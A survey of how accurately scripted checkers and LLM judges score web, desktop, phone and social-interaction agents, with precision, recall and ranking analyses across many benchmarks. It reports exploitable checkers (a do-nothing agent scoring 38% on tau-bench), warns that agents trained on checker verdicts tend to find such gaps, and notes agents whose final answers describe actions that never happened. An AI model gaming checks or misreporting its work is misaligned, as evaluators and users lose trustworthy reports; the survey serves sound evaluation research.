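Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (*AGENTREWARDBENCH*, 2025) ran agents built on four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL) on 351 web tasks. The tasks came from WebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena, its harder successor WorkArena++, and VisualWebArena, where the agent has to interpret images. Six experts, all researchers on web agents, reviewed the 1,302 trajectories. They looked at the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning, and recorded whether the agent had reached the goal, caused side effects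 or repeated actions.

A second annotator labeled GPT-4o's runs on WebArena and agreed with the first in 89.3% of cases. Because experts disagree about roughly one run in ten, no automated scorer can be expected to match their labels perfectly.

The table compares the scripted checkers with three of the 12 LLM judges that Lù and colleagues tested on the same labels. These judges read the agent's actions, its reasoning, and a text version of the final page.

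| Scorer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted checkers | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |

The scripted checkers missed 44% of the real successes. In one WebArena task, the user asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent correctly answered Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the checker marked the answer wrong because it accepts only the name. An LLM judge can recognize that the sentence is correct, but it also tends to accept the agent's claims. When a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box, the agent found it but stopped without buying it. The judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal. Every judge's precision was below 70%, meaning that more than 30% of its positive verdicts were wrong.

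Whether false positives or false negatives matter more depends on how the verdicts are used. When successful runs are used to train a new agent, false positives are worse because they train it to do the wrong thing, while false negatives only lose some data. Lù and colleagues therefore rank the judges by precision. When the verdicts are used to calculate a success rate, the two errors partly cancel out.

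The judge models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Scripts do better in some settings. *EnvOS* (2026) reports that the OpenComputer benchmark's developers found that hard-coded checkers agreed with people better than an LLM judge did.

### Uneven errors on WebArena

The percentages that Lù and colleagues report for WebArena are consistent with 310 trajectories in their test set, so the counts can be calculated.

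| | Experts: success | Experts: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script: success | 64 | 17 | 81 |
| Script: failure | 55 | 174 | 229 |
| Total | 119 | 191 | 310 |

The scripts agreed with the experts on 77% of these trajectories (kappa 0.48). Agreement between two people was 89.3%, which would give a kappa of about 0.78 if both accepted the same share of GPT-4o's runs as the published labels do. The scripts therefore disagreed with the experts much more often than the experts disagreed with each other.

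The undercount also varied widely across agents. On 78 tasks, the scripts credited Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 24 successes and the experts credited it with 43. For Qwen2.5-VL, the counts were 23 and 26. One possible reason is that some models answer in full sentences more often, which an exact-match check marks wrong. Because the undercount was uneven, the scripts ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, by 23 successes to 20, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher, by 33 to 26. Neither gap is large for 78 tasks, so the data don't settle which agent was better. The GPT-4o judge also put Qwen2.5-VL slightly ahead, so replacing the scripts with it would not have restored the experts' order.

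### Correcting a success rate for checker errors

Precision and recall are enough to estimate the true success rate in a set of trajectories. The reported successes multiplied by precision give the number of real successes that the checker found. The true successes multiplied by recall give the same number. Therefore

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

A reported success rate of 20% corresponds to about 30% for the scripted checkers (20% × 0.838 / 0.559) and about 17% for the GPT-4o judge.

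This works only for agents that succeed about as often as the ones in the study, because precision changes with the true success rate. When an agent rarely succeeds, failed runs make up a larger share of the runs the checker accepts. In the 30% example, the checker accepts about 4.6% of failed runs. The next table keeps that rate and the recall of 55.9% fixed and varies only the agent's true success rate.

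| True success rate | Reported rate | Precision | Estimate with precision fixed at 83.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 57% | 15% |
| 30% | 20.0% | 84% | 30% |
| 80% | 45.6% | 98% | 68% |

A safer formula uses f, the share of failed runs that the checker accepts, instead of precision:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (recall − f)

With a reported rate of 45.6%, this gives (0.456 − 0.046) / (0.559 − 0.046), or 80%, the correct value. Experts accepted about 27% of the trajectories on the three largest benchmarks in the study. The simple formula is reasonable at that acceptance rate but misleading for much stronger agents.

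Even the safer formula assumes that recall is the same for every agent and benchmark, and the WebArena counts suggest it isn't. A checker with a recall of 55.9% would give an agent that completed every task a score of about 56%. Agents now score above 80% on OSWorld, so its repaired checkers must reject a much smaller share of correct work.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* proposes another correction for benchmarks where the share of wrong reference answers, e, is known. The corrected rate is e + (1 − 2e) × the reported rate. For BIRD, a benchmark of database queries with e = 11.65%, this lowers a reported 74.9% to 69.1%. The formula treats a pass and a failure as equally likely to be wrong, so an agent that did nothing and scored 0% would have its score corrected to 11.65%, which can't be right. Checkers make the two kinds of error at different rates,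 so a correction has to be based on separate measurements of each.

### 150 recorded failures

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues sampled 150 trajectories from five benchmarks that checkers had marked as failures. They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval, 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases, the agent had done the task and the checker had rejected it. In the other seven, nobody could have completed the task as it stood. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where some met a broken search engine or a CAPTCHA. One OSWorld task asks for the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery data.

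| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Checker errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The samples from single benchmarks are small, so finding no wrong verdicts among 24 WorkArena failures is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. WorkArena's good result makes sense, however, because its checkers look up specific database records rather than interpret an answer.

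The web trajectories came from the collection of Lù and colleagues, so two teams have judged the same pool. In the counts above, experts overturned 55 of WebArena's 229 recorded failures, or 24%, close to the 21.7% that Dong and colleagues found. For VisualWebArena, a similar calculation gives 15%, compared with their 13.0%. This agreement is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one team's standards, but it doesn't show whether the result holds for other agents.

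The labels are less reliable than the interval suggests. Two LLMs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, labeled all 150 trajectories. Two groups of people then labeled 104 of them without seeing the LLMs' answers. These included every case where the LLMs disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 where they agreed. The final labels for the other 46 are the LLMs' shared verdicts, which no person checked.

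The two LLMs agreed on 92.7% of verdicts (kappa 0.71), and the two human groups agreed on 85.6% of their 104 verdicts (kappa 0.59). Agreement between a human group and an LLM was much lower, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.32. The 104 cases were harder than average by design, so these figures probably understate agreement on ordinary trajectories. The two human groups considered 20.2% and 13.5% of those 104 verdicts wrong, and the two LLMs 13.5% and 7.7%. The estimated share of wrong verdicts varies about as much with the choice of rater as it does from sampling error.

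Reviewers also need screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed them, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 detected 8 checker errors instead of 14, and Claude detected 6 instead of 10. An audit of text logs alone would have made the checkers look considerably more accurate than they were.

The 15.3% is a share of failures, so its effect on an agent's score depends on how often the agent fails. At OSWorld's 17.5%, correcting the verdicts would add about 12 points to a score of 30% and 3.5 points to a score of 80%. The share probably rises as agents improve, because more of their remaining failures are on broken tasks. The audit's sample contained no recorded successes, so it could not find any false positives.

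### The same review with a newer agent

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed GPT-5.5's failures on 165 tasks selected from WebArena. They tested it in four set-ups, with 15 or 25 actions and with or without written guidance. All four included a memory aid that recorded its progress. Reviewers overturned a failure only when they could name the fault in the checker and the evidence showed that the agent had met the requirements.

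They found 9 to 14 missed successes per set-up, which raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 points. The missed successes made up 15.5% to 24.6% of the corrected total. Some agents had given the right answer in the wrong format, and others had done the work and then ended the run with an action the checker did not accept.

The review also changed the apparent effect of allowing more actions. Without the written guidance, raising the limit from 15 actions to 25 appeared to lower the number of successes from 49 to 43, which was odd. After the review, the counts were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent loss came from the checker.

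Reviewers overturned 8% to 11% of the recorded failures here, less than half the share on WebArena in the two earlier studies. The difference could come from the newer agent, the selection of tasks or the strict rule for overturning a verdict. Because reviewers checked only failures, their corrections could only raise scores. If the checkers wrongly passed GPT-5.5 on some tasks, the corrected rates still count those tasks as successes.

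### Credit for work that nobody did

The 17 false positives in the WebArena table show that scripts can be too lenient as well. *Establishing Best Practices* found a more extreme case in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks. It scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. An agent that printed the whole database scored 40%, because a few tasks require only that certain text appear in the reply.

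On WebArena, the same paper puts the overestimate at 1.4% to 5.2%. Some of WebArena's checks look for the right words anywhere in the reply and ignore everything else. Others use an LLM, which accepted a total travel time of 53 minutes when the correct answer was 63.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults systematically by running official checkers on solutions already known to be right or wrong. For τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, they built the test cases from each task's reference solution. A correct checker passes the reference itself and fails an empty run. It also fails a near-miss, which leaves out one step or changes one value slightly, and passes an equivalent, which adds something harmless such as an extra look-up.

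The checkers for 89 of the 146 airline and banking tasks passed all these tests. Another 33 rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss. These caught only 53% of near-misses on average, so an agent that skipped a required step had a roughly even chance of passing. On the remaining 24 tasks, the database check could not distinguish a correct run from an empty one, and on 23 of them the checker gave the empty run full marks.

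Zhang and colleagues also audited 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. An LLM read the checkers' code and proposed faults, a second LLM tried to refute them, and the researchers ran counterexamples for many of the faults that were not refuted. They confirmed faults in 27 tasks. In one, the agent has to assign transactions to customers, but the checker compares only five totals, so assigning every transaction to "unknown customer" earns full marks.

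Among the 158 suspected faults that remained after the second LLM's review, 91 made a checker too lenient and 29 made it too strict. The methods detect different errors, which can explain why Lù and colleagues' results appear to show the opposite. Reviewers of real runs see the errors that agents trigger, and an agent can trigger a false negative unintentionally by wording its answer unusually. Constructed solutions show what a checker would accept, even if no agent has produced it. No τ²-bench task rejected an equivalent solution, but an extra look-up is a very mild variation, so this result is little evidence of how the checkers handle unexpected wording or a different route.

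An agent is much more likely to find these gaps if developers train it on the checker's verdicts, because training then rewards whatever the checker accepts. A false positive rate measured on ordinary agents may be far too low for an agent trained this way.

### Repairing the checkers

The simplest way to reduce false negatives is to accept more answers, as XLANG Lab did in OSWorld-Verified. But a looser check can create false positives. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes a web agent, 176 WebArena tasks require only that the reply include certain text, while 45 require an exact match. The first kind of check accepts some wrong answers, and the second rejects some correct ones over harmless differences. The agent's developers also corrected wrong labels on 71 tasks.

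People who solve the tasks again can expose checks that are too strict but rarely ones that are too lenient, so *OSWorld 2.0* also tests the checks in other ways. A coding agent writes unit tests for the scoring, several leading agents attempt each task, and reviewers look separately for unearned credit and for correct work that scores too low. In one example of unearned credit, the user wants the shortest walking route, but a checker that looks only at the stops would accept a driving route.

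The most direct way to test a checker for false positives is to run it on solutions known to be wrong, and the simplest of these comes from an agent that does nothing. Of the ten benchmarks assessed in *Establishing Best Practices*, only one reported the score of any trivial agent. The paper also describes a faulty check in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, that counted an attack on a database as successful if a certain command appeared in the log, even if the database had never executed it. This inflated agents' performance by 32.5%.

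*WebArena Verified* applies several of these repairs to all 812 WebArena tasks. Its developers reviewed every task and reference answer, rewrote ambiguous instructions, and replaced text matching with comparisons that depend on the type of answer. In an example from ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, the agent returns a structured list of the number of orders in each month, and the checker converts "Jan" and "January" to the same form before comparing them.

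The agent also has to state whether it retrieved information, changed something or only navigated to a page. In the original WebArena, an agent could pass some retrieval tasks by opening the right page without reporting what was on it, but such an agent now fails. The checker also reads a log of the traffic between the browser and the website, which records what the agent requested or changed. Researchers can rescore an old run from this log without running the websites again.

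The new format could cause some false negatives of its own, since an agent that does the work but describes it as the wrong type of task would fail. False negatives fell by about 11% for the one baseline agent the developers evaluated. The developers give no comparable figure for false positives.

Scores from the repaired benchmark also need a version number and a task count. The developers' abstract describes a subset of 137 hard tasks, but the documentation describes one of 258. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on 789 of the 812 tasks, because the other 23 need a copy of Wikipedia that the researchers could not download.

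## LLM judges of computer tasks compared with human labels

Developers have to write a scripted checker for every task and often repair it later. An LLM judge needs only the instruction and the recorded trajectory, so it can score tasks that have no checker. Newer judges are often more precise than the 12 in AgentRewardBench, but their accuracy varies greatly with the agents and tasks used to test them.

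### From trajectory to verdict

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebJudge, which judges web tasks in three steps. Suppose a user wants to see two-bedroom rentals that cost $1,500 to $2,500 a month.

1. A model reads the instruction alone and lists its key points, here the number of bedrooms and the price range. The prompt forbids adding requirements that the user didn't state.
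2. The model describes each screenshot separately and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. Only screenshots rated 3 or higher go forward.
3. The model receives the instruction, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions. It writes out its reasoning and ends with "success" or "failure".

The last prompt also defines success in detail. A price filter of $2,000 to $2,500 or a filter for "2+" bedrooms counts as a failure, but a correct search that finds nothing counts as a success. People who label runs without these rules could reasonably decide such cases differently.

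WebJudge doesn't use the agent's stated reasoning or final answer, because some agents don't supply them and Xue and colleagues found that final answers often describe things that never happened. The judge from an older benchmark, WebVoyager, uses the final answer and the screenshots but not the actions. When both judges ran on o4-mini, WebVoyager's verdicts matched human labels 78.7% of the time, compared with 85.7% for WebJudge. A judge given the actions, the final answer and only the last screenshot matched them 79.5% of the time.

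Some judges send everything to the model in a single request, while others use more steps than WebJudge. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an elaborate judge, the Universal Verifier. It writes a list of scored criteria before any model sees the run, because a model that writes and scores the criteria together tends to tailor them to what the agent did. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion.

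### WebJudge's agreement with people

Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on Online-Mind2Web, their benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people labeled every run by six agents, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows the resulting success rates.

| Agent | People | WebJudge with o4-mini | WebJudge with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 71.8% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 59.7% |
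| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 39.8% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 40.1% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 35.8% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 34.7% |

With o4-mini as the judge, success rates differ from those based on human labels by an average of 3.8 points. GPT-4o is a more lenient judge, and its average difference is 7.8 points.

WebJudge with o4-mini also reached 82.0% precision on AgentRewardBench's trajectories, compared with the previous best of 69.8%. Much of the gain came from the newer model, since WebJudge reached 73.7% with GPT-4o, the model used for the earlier result. With o4-mini, WebJudge also missed many real successes, so the agent success rates it estimated were slightly further from the experts' than those of the scripted checkers.

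Other teams have had mixed results with WebJudge. *StructAgent* (2026) reports that a similar judge built on Qwen3.5-27B agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs, or 86%. But when Rosset and colleagues tested WebJudge with o4-mini on 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by a different agent, Microsoft's Fara-7B, it agreed with people on only 64% and accepted 40% of the failed runs as successes. The same judge had reached 85.7% agreement on this benchmark, so it isn't safe to assume that an agreement figure will hold for a different agent and different annotators.

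The Universal Verifier agreed with people on 88% of those 106 runs (kappa 0.58, compared with 0.26 for WebJudge). On another 140 runs, which the team had used to develop the verifier, it accepted 1% of failures but rejected 32% of successes. Those rates imply that people accepted about 58% of the runs and the verifier about 40%, so a judge with almost no false positives can still understate an agent's success rate by about 18 points.

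### Six judging methods on the same phone tasks

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MobileJudgeBench, a benchmark for comparing judges on equal terms. It contains 931 trajectories of four agents attempting 289 tasks in 59 Android apps, drawn from six existing benchmarks. Nine graduate students labeled the trajectories, with two to four independently reviewing each one. The reviewers agreed in 88.4% of pairwise comparisons and settled the rest by discussion. The final labels are 492 successes and 439 failures.

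The researchers ran six judging methods on five models. Five of the methods come from other benchmarks, and the "simple" one is their own. The table shows how often each judge matched the final human labels.

| Method | Main evidence | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidArena | text of actions and screen elements | 87.7% | 88.2% | 79.0% | 84.6% | 83.9% |
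| A3, final state | last screenshot and its screen elements | 83.8% | 76.4% | 78.4% | 81.5% | 78.1% |
| A3, essential states | list of sub-goals, each checked against screenshots | 83.7% | 78.1% | 81.3% | 80.0% | 81.9% |
| SPA-Bench | all screenshots, with taps marked | 89.8% | 90.6% | 84.7% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| AgentRewardBench | last screenshot, screen elements, summary of steps | 89.3% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
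| Simple | actions and up to 48 screenshots | 90.9% | 90.8% | 86.0% | 85.7% | 84.9% |

The best result, 90.9%, came from the simple method with Gemini 3 Flash. It sends the instruction, the actions and the screenshots in one request and asks for a verdict, without listing sub-goals first. (The 90.9% uses the settled labels, so it isn't directly comparable with the 88.4% agreement between individual annotators.)

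The simple method's lead over SPA-Bench's method with the same model is only 1.1 points, which chance could explain. Across 25 comparisons with the other methods, it was significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in none. With GPT-5-mini, it used about 3,500 tokens per trajectory, compared with 21,900 for SPA-Bench's method. WebJudge, which the researchers tested separately with GPT-5-mini, scored 87.6% and used about 70,700 tokens per trajectory.

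These results seem to conflict with those of Rosset and colleagues, who found that an elaborate judge was much better. Both teams, like Xue and colleagues, found that their own judge did best on their own data. Wang and colleagues also had to adapt the other methods, for example by dropping a stage of SPA-Bench's judge that needs special annotations. Extra steps don't seem to help reliably, so developers should check that an elaborate judge beats a simple one on their own tasks.

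It's also hard to say whether the method or the model matters more, because the answer depends on which methods are included. Across the whole table, the method accounts for 49% of the variation in accuracy and the model for 21%. Without the two A3 methods, which are the weakest, the method accounts for 11% and the model for 49%. Wang and colleagues emphasize the model's importance among competitive methods, which is reasonable for readers who have already ruled out the weak ones.

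### How many screenshots a judge needs

The simple method with GPT-5-mini was 83.8% accurate when given only the last screenshot, seven points lower than when given up to 48 screenshots. The other models tested this way gained less from the extra screenshots, and GLM-4.6V gained only about two points. This fits the audit by Dong and colleagues, in which removing screenshots changed many verdicts.

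Giving the judge more screenshots can lower its accuracy, because small text becomes unreadable when many images are shown at low resolution. Wang and colleagues varied the number of screenshots while keeping the total number of pixels constant. GPT-5-mini scored 90.3% with 12 screenshots, 90.8% with 48 smaller ones and 86.7% with 192 tiny ones. In a test with three full-size screenshots, adding the agent's stated reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 1.6 points, while adding only a list of screen elements did not help.

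Only 12 of the 931 trajectories had more than 48 screenshots, so these tests can't show how well judges evaluate long desktop work. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on such work, using recordings with a median of 121 steps. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the recordings within a pair produces failures that look like finished work. In one, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the annotator draws a pentagon and does everything else correctly.

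On the harder part of this test, the best judge was GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording. It recognized 71.8% of successes and 90.0% of failures, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two) of 80.9%. Without the tools, its balanced accuracy was 68.6%. Qwen 3.6 27B scored higher without the tools (77.6%) than with them (70.4%).

These scores are lower than those on the phone tasks partly because the test was deliberately made hard. All the failures are near misses, and the researchers chose the harder items because three other models often misjudged them. Several judges scored above 90% on the easier items. The test is therefore better evidence of how well judges catch subtle mistakes in long runs than of how well they catch the crashes and loops that make up many ordinary failures.

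### Strict and lenient judges

Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. Wang and colleagues examined trajectories that at least four of the five borrowed methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such trajectories were false negatives, while with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of the 78 were false positives.

GPT-5-mini's most common mistake was relying too much on the last screenshot. In one task, the agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen, and judges concluded that the folder didn't exist. Qwen more often accepted incomplete work or overlooked a condition in the instruction, for example by accepting any parking lot when the user had asked for the nearest one. Both models also accepted screens that only looked like the right result.

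A smaller model can be a better judge than a larger one. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of iPhone tasks, compared judges with human labels on 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 Mini agreed with people on 89% of them (kappa 0.77). The full GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.51, because it rejected 27 real successes and accepted one failure.

The prompt can also make a judge stricter. Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team measured this in *CUARewardBench* (2025), which contains 272 trajectories by seven agents on OSWorld tasks, each with fewer than 25 steps. Human annotators marked 139 as successes and 133 as failures, counting any trajectory that left harmful changes behind as a failure. The team tested seven models as judges, and GLM-4.5V was the best.

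| Judge | Precision | Recall | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V, prompt asking only for a verdict on success | 76.8% | 92.8% | 82.0% |
| GLM-4.5V, prompt also asking about mistakes and redundant steps | 82.9% | 77.0% | 80.1% |

The longer prompt raised precision but lowered recall, leaving overall accuracy about the same. In a sample of 53 errors with that prompt, 36% were faults in reasoning and 30% were misread screenshots. One error occurred because the screen didn't show the file size of an image that an agent had compressed to under 600KB. A scripted checker could have read the size from the file.

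The team also combined three judges, built from two models and two prompts, and accepted a verdict only if all three agreed. This raised precision to 89.8%. The published rates imply that the judges agreed on 178 of the 272 trajectories and were right on 163 of those, leaving 94, about a third, without a verdict. Requiring agreement is a sensible way to select training examples, but a benchmark can't leave out a third of its tasks, which are probably the less clear-cut ones. People could label those instead.

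### How judge errors change a ranking

A judge can distort every score without changing the order of the agents. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. Under this judge, an agent that really succeeds 20% of the time would score 42%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score 84%. The gap shrinks from 70 points to 42, but the better agent still scores higher because the judge's error rates are the same for both.

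An LLM judge can rank agents in a different order than human labels do when its error rates differ between agents. Suppose agents A and B attempt the same tasks, and A returns to the home screen whenever it finishes, while B stops on the screen that shows its result. A judge that relies heavily on the last screenshot will miss more of A's successes.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 60 | 50 |
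| Successes the judge misses | 15 | 2 |
| Failures the judge accepts | 4 | 5 |
| Reported successes | 49 | 53 |

The judge is wrong on 26 of 200 runs (13%), and its errors turn A's ten-point lead into a four-point deficit. If the 17 missed successes were spread in proportion to the agents' real successes, the reported scores would be about 55% and 47%, and A would still lead. A judge with 87% overall accuracy can therefore put either agent ahead, depending on how its errors are distributed.

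LLM judges' error rates differ between agents. On Online-Mind2Web, human reviewers scored Operator 5 points above Claude Computer Use 3.7, while WebJudge with o4-mini scored Operator 11 points above, mainly because the judge missed more of Claude's successes than of Operator's. Correcting the scores with error rates measured on other agents doesn't necessarily help. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) tried this on AgentRewardBench and found that the corrected scores were still off by anywhere from almost 10 points too high to almost 19 points too low.

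Wang and colleagues also tested which measures of a judge's quality predict a correct ranking. They treated each combination of an agent and a source benchmark as a separate entry, which gave 24 success rates. They then compared each of the 30 judges' rankings of these entries with the ranking by human labels. Some judges ranked an entry as many as 13 places away from its position under human labels.

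The next table shows each quality measure's rank correlation with how well the judges reproduced the human ranking, and with the size of their errors in success rates. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, which is high only if both are high.

| Measure of the judge | Correct ranking | Error in success rates |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 | −0.72 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | −0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 | −0.79 |
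| Recall | 0.74 | −0.33 |
| Precision | 0.00 | −0.22 |

A judge's precision was unrelated to how accurately it ranked the entries. AndroidArena's method with Claude had a precision of 91.1%, among the highest, but it missed a third of the successes and ranked the entries less accurately than any other of the 30 judges. Ranking judges by precision, as AgentRewardBench does, is therefore a poor way to choose one for a leaderboard.

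The best judge's ranking of the 24 entries had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. But these entries are easier to rank than those on most leaderboards, because their success rates under human labels range from 14% to 89%. The correlation is therefore little evidence that the judge can correctly rank two agents that are three percentage points apart on the same tasks.

### Judges as a training signal

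Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat behavior that earned a reward. An LLM judge can supply that reward in place of a scripted checker. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter agent, UI-TARS-7B, four times on easy tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark, changing only the source of the reward. One run used AndroidWorld's scripted checker, and the other three used the simple judge, each with a different model. The scripted checker then scored all four trained agents.

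| Source of reward | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Success on easy tasks | Success on all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted checker | 94.6% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 93.6% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 75.6% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 93.6% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

Agents trained with more accurate judges performed better. The scripted checker had an advantage because its agent was later scored by the same rules, including any faults in them. The two least accurate judges were equally accurate, and the agent trained with the more precise one, GPT-5.2, did slightly better. That difference is suggestive at most, because the table shows each agent at the best point in its training, and by the end of training the two were tied at 25.9% on the full set. The reported computing time also implies only one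 training run per reward source, so a gap of two or three points could be due to chance.

### Do judges favor their own model family?

There is some evidence from text conversations that LLM judges favor agents from their own model family. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four models judge complaint handling, and each gave its largest advantage to agents from its own family, though the advantage GPT-5 gave was much smaller than the others'. *GAUGE* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents relatively generously in customer service conversations, which inflated their scores but didn't change the ranking.

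Xue and colleagues expected judges to favor their own model family less on computer tasks, because the judge mostly sees screenshots rather than text that another model wrote. Later tests mostly support this. Wang and colleagues measured how much more often a judge accepted failed runs from its own family than failed runs from other agents. Because some agents' failures are harder to recognize, they subtracted the same difference as measured with judges from other families. Averaged over the six methods, Qwen was 8.8 points stricter with its own family. GPT-5-mini was 2.1 points more lenient with its own, a difference that could be due to chance.

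With the simple method alone, however, GPT-5-mini accepted 37.5% of its own family's failures and 10.7% of other families' failures. After the correction, the excess is 11 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 21. This could be due to chance, because the estimate uses only 56 failed runs and is one of several such tests. The test is worth repeating on a larger sample because GPT-5-mini is one of the most accurate judges in the study.

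In *iOSWorld*, the usual judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, was if anything stricter with GPT agents. It passed 39.1% of Claude's runs, compared with 35.2% for a Gemini judge, but its pass rate for GPT agents was on average three percentage points lower than the Gemini judge's.

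## LLM judges of social interaction

Little in a role-play can be checked against plain facts, so researchers test LLM judges against people's opinions. But people often disagree about whether a character was believable or a friendship suffered. Much of the case for using LLM judges to score social interaction comes from SOTOPIA's 2023 validation study, which later work still cites.

### The 2023 validation

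Zhou and colleagues sampled 222 episodes for people to rate, of which 180 were between two models and 42 involved at least one person. The raters were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a paid test that asked them to score a sample episode and explain their scores. Only 43 of 235 workers qualified, partly because the researchers rejected those whose scores differed too much from their own. The human labels therefore reflect the researchers' reading of the scoring rules more than ordinary opinion.

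Two workers rated each episode. They scored both characters on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions and gave a reason for every score, which took about 15 minutes. GPT-4 received the same instructions and also had to give reasons. The researchers compared GPT-4's scores with the workers' average scores.

The workers' agreement with each other was moderate, with a kappa of 0.503. To calculate it, the researchers merged each 11-point scale into five equal bands. Their version of kappa assumes that two raters would choose the same band one time in five by chance, so 0.503 means that they actually did so in

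0.2 + 0.8 × 0.503 = 0.60

or about 60% of cases. The 0.503 is a plain average of seven very different figures. The table shows them beside GPT-4's correlations with the workers' average scores.

| Dimension | Kappa between workers | GPT-4 and workers, characters played by models | GPT-4 and workers, characters played by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
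| Relationship | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secret | 0.95 | 0.22 | none given |

Three dimensions (secrets, social rules and financial benefits) raise the average kappa, and the other four average only 0.28. On goal completion, two workers chose the same band only about half the time, so GPT-4's correlation of 0.71 with their average score is good. On secrets, the workers nearly always agreed because few characters revealed any, and GPT-4's low correlation depends on those few cases.

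Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could, with some caution, stand in for human raters on some dimensions when models play the characters, but only on goal completion when people do. This conclusion applies only to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Llama 2 was a much worse judge, with a correlation of 0.24 with human ratings on goal completion. Adding descriptions of each score range to the instructions didn't help GPT-4, whose correlation stayed at 0.71 on goal completion and fell from 0.45 to 0.35 on believability.

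### Scoring people and models with the same judge

The paper says that GPT-4's correlations with the workers drop on every dimension except goal completion when people play the characters, but its table shows that the correlation on social rules also rises. Some of the drops are small, and the 42 episodes contain at most 84 characters played by people, so only the drop on financial benefits is clearly larger than chance would explain. Still, the correlations were low on several dimensions when people played. This matters for SOTOPIA's human trial because GPT-4 scored both the people and the models in it.

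A low correlation makes real differences hard to detect. If the judge's errors don't depend on who played the character, a difference between people and models, measured in standard deviations, shrinks roughly in proportion to the correlation r, and the number of conversations needed to detect it grows by a factor of 1/r². Compared with using the workers' ratings, a study would need about 1.6 times as many conversations for goal completion (r = 0.78) and about 14 times as many for believability (r = 0.27). In the trial, people scored higher than GPT-4 on goal completion, the dimension on which the judge was best, but not on believability. The judge's believability scores are therefore weak evidence that people and GPT-4 were equally believable, although the human raters in the trial didn't find people more believable either.

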